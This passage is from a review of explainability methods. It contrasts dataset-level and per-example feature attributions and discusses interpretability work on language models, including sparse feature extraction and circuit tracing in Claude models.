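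Scientists may need both dataset-level and per-example scores for the same model. *Gaussian perturbation interpretability for regression techniques to understand retrieval black-boxes* (2026) discusses models that estimate an atmosphere's composition from its spectrum. A dataset-level score can show that estimates of carbon dioxide generally depend on wavelengths around 4.3 micrometres, which is physically plausible. But a single faint detection may depend almost entirely on a few measurements. A per-example score can identify them, and their uncertainty limits how much the scientist can claim.

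Per-example scores can also be used to test whether a feature matters in general. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) does this by treating a gene's Shapley values for different patients as repeated observations. The patients must not be in the training data. The test takes the trained model as given, so it doesn't account for how the model might differ if it were trained on another sample.

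A correct average doesn't prove that the individual scores are correct. Suppose a feature has a true importance of 4 for one patient and 0 for another. A method that gives 2 to both gets the average right but both individual scores wrong. *LUCID* (2026) reports that errors cancel in this way in methods that change a feature without properly accounting for the patient's other values. Its own method tries to estimate which values are plausible for each individual.

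*Regional Explanations* derives individual explanations from population-level scores. It groups examples for which a feature has similar importance, computes a population-level score within each group, and assigns that score to every example in the group. This lets researchers apply statistical tests for dataset-level scores to individual explanations, but everyone in a group gets the same explanation.

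Research on small sets of decisive features has also moved toward whole datasets. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) describes a loan model in which income alone may be enough to explain one applicant's result but not the results in general. The dataset-level problem can be easier to compute. The paper cites a proof that, under certain assumptions about the data, a simple step-by-step search comes within a constant factor of the best set for the whole dataset. No comparable approximation is possible for single predictions.

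### Language models

In a language model, an attribution usually gives a score to each word or part of a word. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) tested how stable such explanations are for text and images. Suppose a classifier labels a review negative, and the explanation selects the words "not worth the money". If the classifier still predicts "negative" from these words alone, restoring a few other words shouldn't change the prediction. The method repeatedly restores random words and estimates how often the prediction stays the same. Earlier guarantees required heavily smoothed classifiers and were often too conservative to be useful. A stable explanation can still be incomplete, because other words might have led to the same prediction.

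Models that write text are harder to explain this way because they predict one word at a time, and each prediction depends on the prompt and everything written so far. For a 100-word prompt and a 200-word answer, scoring every earlier word at each step produces almost 40,000 scores, which still don't show what the model did with the words.

Some researchers therefore look for features inside the network, where "feature" means a pattern of internal activity that stands for something recognisable, rather than an input. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extracted up to 34 million such features from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They interpreted a feature by looking at the texts and images that activated it most. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it. This method produces a catalogue of features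 for a whole corpus, but it doesn't explain any particular answer.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku processed single prompts. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active before it answered "Austin". Replacing them with features for California changed the answer to "Sacramento", which is stronger evidence that the model used the Texas features than a plausible map of its computation alone. But the method gave the researchers a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

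Tracing a single prompt also depends on a whole corpus. The researchers first had to train a replacement for parts of the network on many texts, and they named the replacement's features by looking at examples that activated them. If a feature's name fits most of those examples but not the prompt being traced, the explanation of that prompt will be wrong.
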